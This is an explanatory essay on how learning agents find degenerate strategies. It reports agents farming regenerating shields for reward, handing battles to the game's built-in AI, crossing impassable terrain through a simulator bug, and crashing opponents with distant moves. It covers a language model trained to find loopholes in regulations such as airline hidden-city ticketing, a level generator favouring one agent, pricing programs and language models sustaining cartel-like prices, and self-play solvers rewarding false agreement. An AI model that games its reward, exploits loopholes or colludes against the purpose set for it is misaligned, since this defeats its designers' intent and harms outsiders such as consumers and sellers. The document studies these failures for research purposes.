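*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learned agent controls each friendly unit and sees only its own surroundings. The game's built-in AI, a hand-written script, commands the enemy. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The benchmark measures how often the agents win.

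Winning is rare for untrained agents, so the designers added rewards for progress along the way. *Shapley Machine* (2025) and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which both use the benchmark, give the same constants:

reward = damage dealt + 10 × enemies killed + 200 for winning

The benchmark then rescales the total so that a perfect battle earns 20.

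Some enemies are Protoss, a faction whose units have shields. An attacker has to remove a unit's shield before it can hurt the unit, and the shield grows back if the unit takes no damage for a while. The reward counted shield damage as damage. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had a chance to finish off a Protoss unit, they held back, let its shield recover, and destroyed the shield again.

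One of the benchmark's battles pits three friendly Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight at close range. In the standard game, a Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, so the five have 750 points in total, including 250 of shield. A clean win earns 750 + 50 + 200 = 1,000, and the rescaling divides all rewards by 50.

| How the battle goes | Damage | Kills | Win | Total | Rescaled |
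|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean win | 750 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 20 |
| All five shields recharge once, then a win | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 1,250 | 25 |
| Agents strip all five shields five times, kill nobody, and time runs out | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 | 25 |

One extra round of shields is worth 250 points, more than the bonus for winning. The last row of the table shows a game that is a defeat by the benchmark's own standard but scores a quarter more than the clean win.

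In practice, farming is limited because the clock may not allow five rounds, Zealots hit back, and discounting reduces the value of a later win. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the victory bonus by 70 steps halves its value. Farming makes the most sense for agents that can't yet win reliably, because they lose little by postponing a win they probably wouldn't have got. Samvelyan doesn't say whether the agents usually went on to win, so the recollection could describe the second row, the third, or something in between.

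A return above 20 can also serve as a simple warning sign. The maximum of 20 is calculated as if agents could remove each point of shield only once, so a higher return means that some shield has grown back and the agents have been rewarded for removing it again.

Dharna and colleagues say that the designers patched the exploit, but not how. The obvious fix is to deduct a point from the agents' reward for every point the enemy regains. Agents then lose 50 when the enemy recharges and earn 50 for shooting those points off again, so the cycle gains them nothing, and with discounting they lose a little.

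The repair may have been incomplete. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, an index of problems and proposed changes for the benchmark, lists two open items about reward. One is a proposal, more than three years old, titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal", and the other is a report titled "Bug in Reward function". Titles are weak evidence, and these may concern a different flaw from the one Samvelyan remembers. But if the proposal's title is accurate, someone found well after the benchmark's release that agents could still earn reward by letting enemies heal.

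### Letting the game's own AI fight

The designers might have prevented agents from collecting the same reward repeatedly by rewarding only victory. Agents would then receive a single reward, at the end of the game, for the outcome the designers wanted.

Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, described early experiments without the extra rewards for progress. The agents' reward rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. In fact, the agents were leaving their zone of control and letting StarCraft II's built-in AI take over the battle, which it fought fairly well.

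The reward was accurate here, because the agents' side did win the battles. But the benchmark was meant to measure how well learned agents coordinate, and these agents won by getting the game's built-in AI, a script a games company had written years earlier, to fight for them. The same script also controlled the enemy.

Unsurprisingly, training found this strategy, since leaving the zone is easier to learn than fighting and only requires walking in one direction for long enough. To fight well, agents must learn when to retreat, whom to shoot and how to avoid wasting shots on a dying target, while several teammates are also learning. A team acting almost at random will win far more often if it wanders out of the zone by accident than if it stays and fights.

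The repaired boundary kept the built-in AI from stepping in, and another rule in the published benchmark limits how much agents can rely on skills built into the game. Agents can see to a distance of 9 but may attack only enemies within a shooting range of 6. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that this keeps units from relying on StarCraft's attack-move command, which automatically walks a unit toward a distant enemy and opens fire. Commercial games have many such conveniences for human players, and an agent can use them without learning the skills they automate.

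### Crashing the opponent, and crossing the uncrossable

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament. The students' programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, where the first to get five in a row won. One entry was a neural network produced by digital evolution. Lehman and colleagues recount that it often won by opening with a move extremely far from the centre. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

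If the move lands a million squares away in both directions, a program that stores the whole board as a grid needs a trillion cells, or about a terabyte at one byte per cell. That is far more memory than any student's computer had in 1997. The network could produce such a move because it encoded moves with output units that grew exponentially, which let a small network represent a huge range of coordinates.

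The move was legal, and nothing was obviously wrong with the tournament's rules or scoring. The flaw was in the other players' programs. An opponent that stored a list of occupied squares instead of a grid would have needed only a few bytes to record the distant move, and could have kept working towards five in a row while the network wasted its turn. The exploit therefore depended on the opponents, but they were finished programs that could not learn from losing.

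*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes artificial commanders trained for the US Army's research laboratory in a modified StarCraft II and in OpSim, a military simulator. In both, a Blue Force had to fight its way past a Red Force in a desert. In the StarCraft version, the main obstacle was a wadi, a dry riverbed that units could cross only at a few points.

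In early experiments, the agent found a flaw that let armoured units drive across impassable terrain. The team noticed only when they examined the trained agent's behaviour. The rewards help explain why training would favour this shortcut. The StarCraft version gave 10 points for crossing the wadi, and OpSim applied a penalty at every step for each kilometre between a unit and its goal. A crossing point has military value because vehicles can't cross the ground around it, so the defender knows where to wait. A commander who can ignore that terrain has a much easier problem to solve, and the casualty figures would not show this.

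The scoring also rewarded sacrificing units. The StarCraft version gave 10 points for destroying a Red unit and took away 10 for losing a Blue one, so sacrificing one unit to destroy two gained 10 points. Goecks and colleagues warn that their trained agents would sacrifice units whenever this raised the final reward, which a human commander might not accept. They had included the penalty for losses to discourage this, but found it hard to balance against the other goals. Unlike the wadi flaw, which is a bug, this problem can't be solved by debugging, because it depends on how many Red units a Blue one is worth.

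### Loopholes in written rules

The same thing can happen when the game consists of regulations. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems and trained a language model to score well in them. For 32 of the systems, they took real regulations and removed later amendments that had closed a loophole. They planted loopholes in another 20, and the last 20 moved those planted loopholes into invented worlds.

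Training worked as a loop:

1. The model read the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches so far, and wrote a batch of plans in plain English.
2. A second language model, which did not learn, translated each plan into specific actions, worked out their effects and gave the plan a score.
3. A plan that broke a patch earned 0. A valid plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the batch.
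4. The system turned each successful loophole into a new patch, added it to the rules, and started again.

One of the real cases concerns airline tickets. A flight from A to C with a change at B is sometimes cheaper than a flight from A to B, so a traveller bound for B can buy the longer ticket and leave the airport at B, which airlines dislike. The simulated traveller earned one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model suggested this trick, along with bringing only hand luggage (checked bags go on to C) and keeping frequent-flyer numbers off the booking. Its plan got around nine of the ten amendments that the researchers had removed.

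Across the 32 real cases, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the removed amendments, meaning it found a loophole that the amendment would have closed. Of the strategies it produced, 90.85 percent matched a real amendment. The language model that judged the matches agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs. Four other models trained the same way rediscovered between 46 and 52 percent of the amendments.

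Liu and colleagues tested how much of this was due to training by comparing it with three methods that left the model unchanged but were allowed the same number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many plans at once | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Asking again after each patch | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
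| Breeding new plans from earlier ones | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

The untrained model already found more than half of the real loopholes, and it may well have read about some of them, since the researchers collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents. The trained model beat the best alternative by about 7.5 percentage points, but in the invented worlds it did worse than sampling many plans. Liu and colleagues respond that planted loopholes run out quickly, whereas with real rules it is useful to keep searching after each patch. They also found that a model trained only on the real rules beat models trained directly on the other two sets by more than 15 points, although that figure is for the best of several saved versions. These results support the claim that reward can steer a language model into loopholes more strongly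 than the claim that the model discovers them through training.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that nobody told the model to look for loopholes. However, the loop bans each loophole as soon as it succeeds and gives extra reward for beating a record that earlier loopholes may have set, which is a fairly strong hint to look for more.

The researchers also checked whether the model was exploiting the simulator, as the armoured units did, rather than the rules. Human annotators accepted 89.8 percent of a sample of translations from plan to action, and the trained model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. These results make it unlikely that the model was mainly exploiting the simulator's quirks, though about one translation in ten was doubtful.

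When the team extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems, the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches, although its best scores levelled off early. Many later plans used the old mechanism in wording that complied with the patch. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first success but did little to reduce the number of loopholes found. When the researchers asked the trained model to judge its own loopholes, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

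Only the model learns in these systems. Each patch is a response to the model's plans, just as the hiders locked the ramps in response to the seekers, but the process that writes the patches never improves.

### What competition adds

Agents don't need an improving opponent to find an exploit. The StarCraft benchmark's opponents followed a script, the tic-tac-toe programs were finished before the tournament began, and the rule systems had no learning opponent. An improving opponent does, however, change how much an agent can gain from a flaw.

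In hide-and-seek, the bug that let seekers surf on boxes would gain them more points as the hiders got better at legitimate defence. Early in training, a seeker could roll up to a hider and look at it, so surfing would have gained it nothing. After the hiders learned ramp defence, a well-built fort kept the seekers out for all 144 scored steps, for a total of −144. If a seeker could surf to the fort, jump in within 60 steps and keep a hider in view for the other 84, its team would finish with −60 + 84 = 24, a gain of 168 points.

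The hiders' progress also left the seekers with fewer ways to win. If the hiders had never learned to lock the ramps, the seekers could have kept using them, and there would have been little training pressure toward anything stranger. A competent opponent blocks the ordinary ways of winning one at a time, and learning shifts toward the remaining strategies, which in a flawed simulator will include some that exploit its flaws.

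Competition can remove some exploits, as it did when the hiders learned to lock the boxes, but a rival can only respond with the moves that the game gives it. The designers had included locking for other reasons, and it happened to work against surfing, though it took more time than small teams had. The seekers had no move that could stop the endless run.

Goecks and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can help detect and repair faults in a simulator. Competition should make it better at this, because as each side improves, the other has more to gain from finding new bugs. It is hard to know when the search is finished. OpenAI, the company behind the hide-and-seek project, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies that emerged. A long period without new strategies is poor evidence that no exploits remain, since box surfing appeared after 270 million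 episodes without a new stage. Baker and colleagues had earlier believed that their game would probably never go beyond four stages, and they later concluded that, as it stands, it will probably never go beyond six.

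## Collusion between agents

Agents collude when they raise their rewards together in a way that defeats the purpose of making them compete or keeping them separate. Competition can only restrain agents if they have nothing to gain by helping each other. The second-price auction described earlier, for example, was safe against a lone bidder but not against two who cooperated. Collusion is a degenerate solution that requires at least two agents, whereas a seeker can surf on a box whatever its teammates do.

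Players can't collude in a two-player zero-sum game, because they can't both gain. When players do collude, someone else usually loses, such as the seller in an auction.

Agents that raise their rewards together are colluding if their designer was relying on them to compete or to test one another. The robots that learned to pass each other in a corridor also raised their rewards together, but their designer wanted them to. Collusion cannot be identified from the behaviour alone. Collusion does not require an agreement, because agents that exchange no messages can each adjust to what the other does until they settle into a pattern that rewards them both.

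### PAIRED and the favoured antagonist

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, a method that trains an agent on tasks that another agent builds. It involves three learners. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, the antagonist attempts the same tasks, and a level generator (the "adversary" in the paper) builds them. The level generator's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the one it obtains. Nobody knows the best achievable result, so the antagonist's score stands in for it:

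measured regret = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

Here θ is the settings of the task, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and U is the agent's return under those settings.

PAIRED rewards the generator most for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score 0, or for an easy maze that both agents solve. A generator rewarded only for lowering the protagonist's score would build impossible mazes. In tests on an unfamiliar labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained by a score-lowering generator and 0 percent for agents trained on random mazes.

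The generator finished each maze before the agents entered it, so both faced the same walls. Dharna and colleagues report that training failed in a robotics version, where the generator changed the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot was moving. The generator appeared to distinguish between the two agents, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist.

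Invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose a robot scores a point for every metre it walks.

| | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Measured regret | Best possible score under the protagonist's forces | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mild forces on both | 50 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Antagonist helped, protagonist hindered | 90 | 10 | 80 | 12 | 2 |

Measured regret rises from 0 to 80, although neither robot walks any better. The protagonist's true regret falls from 10 to 2, so it has less left to learn. If the antagonist would manage 11 metres under the same forces as the protagonist, 79 of the 80 points come from unequal treatment and only 1 from a difference in skill. The formula assumes that both agents face the same θ, but the generator had found a way to give each a different one.

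PAIRED needs the antagonist and the generator to work together, which the simplest remedy for collusion would prevent. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the antagonist and generator jointly play their best response to the protagonist, the protagonist achieves the smallest possible worst-case regret. Versions with no permanent antagonist broke this coordination, and their agents learned to solve less complex mazes. The generator is supposed to build tasks that suit the antagonist's skills, but in the robotics version it could help the antagonist more directly.

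Dharna and colleagues never fully worked out how the generator told the agents apart. They suggest that the two agents may have begun to visit different states, such as different postures, so the generator could tell from the current state which one was moving. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the generator could recognise. They report no scores or test of this explanation, so their account is good evidence that the experiment failed but weaker evidence that the antagonist actively helped.

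The explanation matters because the protagonist may be able to defend itself by copying the antagonist's policy. With that option, it should never do worse than the antagonist on any task at an equilibrium. If the generator recognised the antagonist only by the states it visited, it would give a perfect copy the same help. But the protagonist doesn't observe the antagonist, so training may never produce such a copy.

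In Dennis and colleagues' experiment with a simulated one-legged hopper, the generator received only the time step as input, and both agents received the same forces. This rules out the favouritism, though that may not be why the team chose the set-up. It also prevents the generator from responding to what a robot is doing.

### Pricing programs

Simulated markets provide much more evidence than the PAIRED anecdote. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simulated firms set prices at the same time, over and over, with no communication and no instruction to collude. Customers shift gradually toward the cheaper firm. Each firm used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values, one for each action in each state. The state s was the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action a was the next price.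 After each period the program updated one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over all prices a′ available in the next state s′. A program usually charged the price with the highest value but sometimes tried a random one, and these random choices became rarer until they stopped. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, many lasting hundreds of thousands of periods.

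They measured success by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 when the firms earn what they would in the equilibrium of a single period, and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist that owned both. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of 0.22, while the monopoly price is about 1.92 and gives each 0.34. The programs reached a profit gain of 0.85, or a profit of about 0.32 each.

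Calvano and colleagues did not treat high prices alone as proof of collusion. Economists generally also require a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes any firm that cuts them. A firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level to about 1.66 earns 0.41 for one period, a gain of 0.07. If its rival responds so that both charge the competitive price in the next period, the firm loses about 0.11, more than it gained from the cut.

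To test for punishment, the researchers let the programs settle, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Prices also stayed well above the competitive level with three or four firms, though the gap shrank as firms were added.

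### Punishment or incomplete learning?

The main objection is that the programs may simply have stopped learning too early. Each update changes a single entry in the table, so a program can keep undervaluing a low price that it tried at a bad moment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin blamed imperfect exploration for seemingly collusive prices, and it also proves that play can lock in at high prices once experimentation ends. This can happen without any threat of punishment, because each firm's program has failed to learn that cutting its price would be profitable.

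Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 by separating "genuine" collusion, which a punishment scheme sustains, from "spurious" high prices, which occur when agents fail to find profitable price cuts. They classified their own result as genuine because of how the agents responded to forced price cuts and because prices depended on the discount factor. Dependence on the discount factor is a reasonable test, since a firm that cares little about future profit has little reason to fear punishment.

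Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment claim more strictly. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, switched learning off, and repeated the forced price cut. This reproduced the original pattern: the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their earlier behaviour. But when the researchers forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price still fell in 960 pairs. This alone doesn't refute the claim, because a punishment rule could in principle respond to any departure, but punishing a firm for raising its price would be an odd way to defend a cartel.

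In 914 pairs of programs, play returned to the same pattern from all 225 states, so the return of high prices after a forced cut shows little about why the programs charge them. The researchers also calculated the best possible response to each rival's fixed policy, instead of testing only a single-period price cut. That cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best response, which the programs had never tried, raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.

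Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium of the repeated game, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's main experiment used a fixed training length and periodic restarts, unlike the original. They also reran their tests on five pairs of agents trained in the original way, which is a small sample given how much the two studies disagree.

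Both sides agree that the high prices depend on the two programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, a price index (0 at the competitive level, 1 at the monopoly level) fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier run a similar test in which the programs kept learning, and the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent before partly recovering.

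The case that these programs collude, as economists define it, is therefore weaker than it looked in 2020. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as one kind of high algorithmic pricing. For a designer who set two programs against each other to get competitive prices, the result is degenerate either way. Both firms profit, the designer's purpose is defeated, and the outcome is stable as long as training doesn't find a profitable price cut. The repair does depend on why prices are high. Better exploration should undo a failure to learn, but it could leave a working punishment scheme in place or even help programs find one.

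### Language models in the same market

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests whether language models punish a rival for cutting its price. The test copies a running market, forces one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compares the rival's next price with its price in the undisturbed market. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. A firm that only maximises its current profit would have a response of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so a response must be higher than that to count as punishment.

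The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different opponents and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run for each opponent. The price index is defined as before, and the last column is in units of one period's competitive profit.

| Opponent in training | Price index with its copy | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from making the cut |
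|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | no clear gain or loss |
| A rival that repeats the model's last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that keeps undercutting | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last two pairs charge nearly the same price and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only the pair trained against the undercutting rival defends its prices. The model trained against the price-copying rival had learned that its own price cuts get a bad response, so it made none. It had never faced a rival's cut and ignores one when it comes. The paper's strongest point is that prices and profits alone don't show this difference.

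However, the enforcement is weak. Price cuts of up to 5 percent are profitable even against the pair that matches them, and that pair's result held in only four of nine training runs. The matching was also a by-product. The rival would have stopped undercutting for ten periods if the model had responded with a costly price war, but the models tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely to learn it. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience. When the researchers forced price wars into the language model's training, it learned them, but in three of four runs its copies used them only in situations like the forced ones.

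Models that the researchers prompted but did not train rarely punished price cuts. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 responded to a cut more strongly than self-interest would explain, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never carried them out.

Tran and Yu also conclude that Q-learners punish in this market. Their test forces a price cut for one period, as the original test did, so it doesn't address the finding that a better-planned response would be profitable. Their experiments on trained language models cover only small models and two firms, so they don't show what larger models would learn with more exploration.

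### When one model sets problems and another solves them

Some language models now train on problems they write themselves. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) describes one such method, Absolute Zero, in which a single model writes coding tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. A program checks the tasks and supplies the right answers. This setup resembles PAIRED without an antagonist, and it can fail badly.

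Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied why. Their proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. They varied three things:

- The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured either against the program's real output ("grounded") or against the output that the proposer claims ("intrinsic").
- The solver earns reward for matching the real output (grounded), or for agreeing with its own other attempts (intrinsic). If k of its 16 answers to a problem agree, each of them earns k/16.
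- A data gate either admits only programs that run and print the same output twice, or admits every proposal that the software can read.

The researchers also ran each combination in a tiny programming language whose programs always output one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the test in the tiny language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
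|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Agents learned in every run with the gate, and training collapsed in every Python run without it. Why it collapsed depended on the solver's reward. When the solver had to match the real output, the proposer filled training with programs whose output changed from run to run, so the reward carried little information. Such programs can't be written in the tiny language, and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting level there.

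An intrinsic solver and a grounded proposer can both earn the maximum reward when every answer is wrong. Suppose a program prints 7 and all 16 of the solver's answers are 0. Because the answers agree, each earns the full reward of 1. The proposer's reward depends on how many answers match the real output, and none do, so it earns 1 − 0 = 1. Neither role then has any incentive to change. In the two Python runs of this kind, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps.

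Oddly, this happened faster when the proposer had access to the truth. Pu and colleagues attribute this to such a proposer writing clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver can most easily come to agree with it. But they also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

Small leaks in the gate harmed training before they noticeably lowered test scores. When the gate let through 5 percent of the bad programs, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. At a 20 percent leak the model still scored 0.651, but at 40 percent it scored 0.004. The false agreement is still possible with a strict gate, since the solver's answers can all agree and be wrong even when the program is good, but this didn't happen in these runs. Learning eventually stalled with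 the strict gate, when fewer than 1 percent of proposals were entering training, but Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited capacity to invent new problems. Loosening the gate to a 20 percent leak did not let in a larger share of proposals, and the strict gate gave the best test scores.

The failure in the intrinsic-solver runs is better described as reward hacking by the solver than as collusion, though the proposer's choice of tasks may speed it up. It resembles collusion because the designers set the proposer to challenge the solver, yet both roles can collect full reward while the challenge achieves nothing. The fact that one model plays both roles doesn't settle the matter, since self-play with copies is normal. But the solver doesn't need a partner to agree with itself. It could do so on a fixed list of questions, and the proposer would be rewarded for the failure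 without having caused it. Training a solver on a frozen set of tasks would help separate the two explanations. If it collapsed just as quickly, there would be little reason to call the failure collusion.

### Penalising collusion directly

A designer could also subtract points for collusion. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, did this for two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. Their objective for a policy π is

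J(π) = u(π) − λₑ e(π) − λ_c c(π) − λₓ x(π)

The payoff u is the agent's average reward against ordinary opponents. Exploitability e is the extra payoff that hostile opponents get from the agent, c is how often the agent joins in harmful coordination with a willing partner, and x is the harm to outsiders or to the group as a whole. The λ weights set how heavily e, c and x are penalized.

A test for collusion should catch bidders who keep their bids low at the seller's expense. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 4 and can bid 1, 2 or 3, with ties splitting the gain. If both bid 3, each expects to gain 0.5. If both bid 1, each expects to gain 1.5, and the seller receives 1 instead of 3.

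The models first imitated example games and then trained on the new objective. The table gives exploitability (lower is better) before any of this training and at the checkpoint the researchers selected afterwards.

| Game | λₑ, λ_c, λₓ | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 2.4, 1.0, 1.8 | unchanged | 5.00 → 1.25 |
| Repeated auction | 1.2, 1.0, 1.8 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.04 → 0.13 |
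| Bargaining over one pie | 3.0, 2.0, 1.8 | 0.00 → 2.00 | 1.50 → 0.00 |
| Bargaining over three kinds of item | 3.0, 2.0, 1.8 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.78 → 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.21 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.00 |

Exploitability fell in five of the ten cases and rose in four. The main results look better because they include only the bargaining game that suited each model, a choice that Arumugam and colleagues explain. In the game chosen for Gemma, its payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93.

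None of this shows whether collusion fell, because the results include only a combined "safety" score, with no separate score for collusion. The combined score is also hard to interpret. In Kuhn poker, the formula reduces to payoff minus 1.5 times exploitability. Gemma's final version had a payoff of 0.249 and an exploitability of 0, so its score should be 0.249, but the reported score is −0.379. The text and the table also give different figures for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma.

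It is also unclear whether the penalties affected training at all. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that beat the average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, they are 1 above and 1 below the average, and they still are after a shared penalty of 2 is subtracted from both. Arumugam and colleagues know this and say they calculate exploitability separately for each attempt. But the algorithm as printed subtracts one combined penalty from every attempt, which would cancel out. They also warn that using the same opponent for two purposes is "an implementation bug that nullifies the safety gradient", yet their list of opponents repeats several strategies across groups.

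Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that their games all have two players and a fixed set of actions, that results depend on when training stops, and that the method can't help where no learnable equilibrium exists. For example, Qwen's exploitability in Kuhn poker was 0 at step 75 but 0.85 at the end of training. They compared the method only with the untrained and imitation-trained models, not with a model given the same reinforcement learning without penalties, so any improvement could come from ordinary practice at the games.

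Even a penalty that worked as intended would need a definition of harmful coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner used to measure collusion always cooperates, and in the single-pie game it asks for exactly half. A designer would usually want an agent to cooperate with either partner.

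## Strategies that work only with familiar partners or opponents

An agent can earn its reward in training and still lack the skill its designer wanted. This happens when it overfits to the co-players it trained with. In a cooperative game, let U(A, B) be the average score when agents A and B play together, and let A′ be an agent that the same method produced in a separate training run. Self-play raises U(A, A). The gap

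U(A, A) − U(A, A′)

measures how much of that score depends on meeting a copy.

Whether such a strategy is degenerate depends on whom the agent was supposed to play with. Always stepping left is fine for two robots that only meet each other in a corridor, but the same habit is degenerate if they also have to pass robots that step right.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and can score up to 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a partner a hint by pointing out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. Three misplayed cards end the game.

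A hint can carry more information if the players have agreed on a code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that could use the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card.

Such tricks raise the self-play score quickly, as *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* explains, but an unfamiliar partner doesn't know the code. Blue works no better than red as a signal, so another training run may settle on a different code.

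Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but each player gets the points only if both choose the same lever. Agents trained together through self-play learn to pull one of the 1-point levers, because they can always match. But the nine levers are interchangeable, so separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

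Their method, Other-Play, starts from a list Φ of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. During training, the partner acts through a relabelling φ drawn at random from Φ, and the agent learns the policy π that maximises

the average of U(π, φ(π)) over all φ in Φ.

In the lever game, Φ contains every reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers. Suppose a policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls a 1-point lever. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so both players pull it with probability p². Both go for a 1-point lever with probability (1 − p)², and then match one time in nine. The average score is

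0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 at p = 0, 0.9 at p = 1, and below 0.9 everywhere in between. The odd lever would be the better choice even if it paid only 0.12, but self-play would never choose it.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable too, so Hu and colleagues reshuffled them separately for each agent during training. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. With two of the methods, the agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

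| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so the collapse can't be predicted from them. Card prediction helped slightly more than Other-Play, although it doesn't use symmetry, which suggests that interchangeable colours are only part of the problem. Reshuffling colours also can't remove a code that treats all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

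*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a cleaner example of this limit. Two players choose between two levers, twice. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Other-Play rates the two plans as equally good, but an agent that repeats will fail to match one that switches. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models with another lever game. The levers have identical payoffs, and each player sees its own random numbering, so the players can't succeed just by both choosing lever 1.

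Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would do with people. The two agents had different training set-ups, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference in the players' scores.

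### Cooking with people

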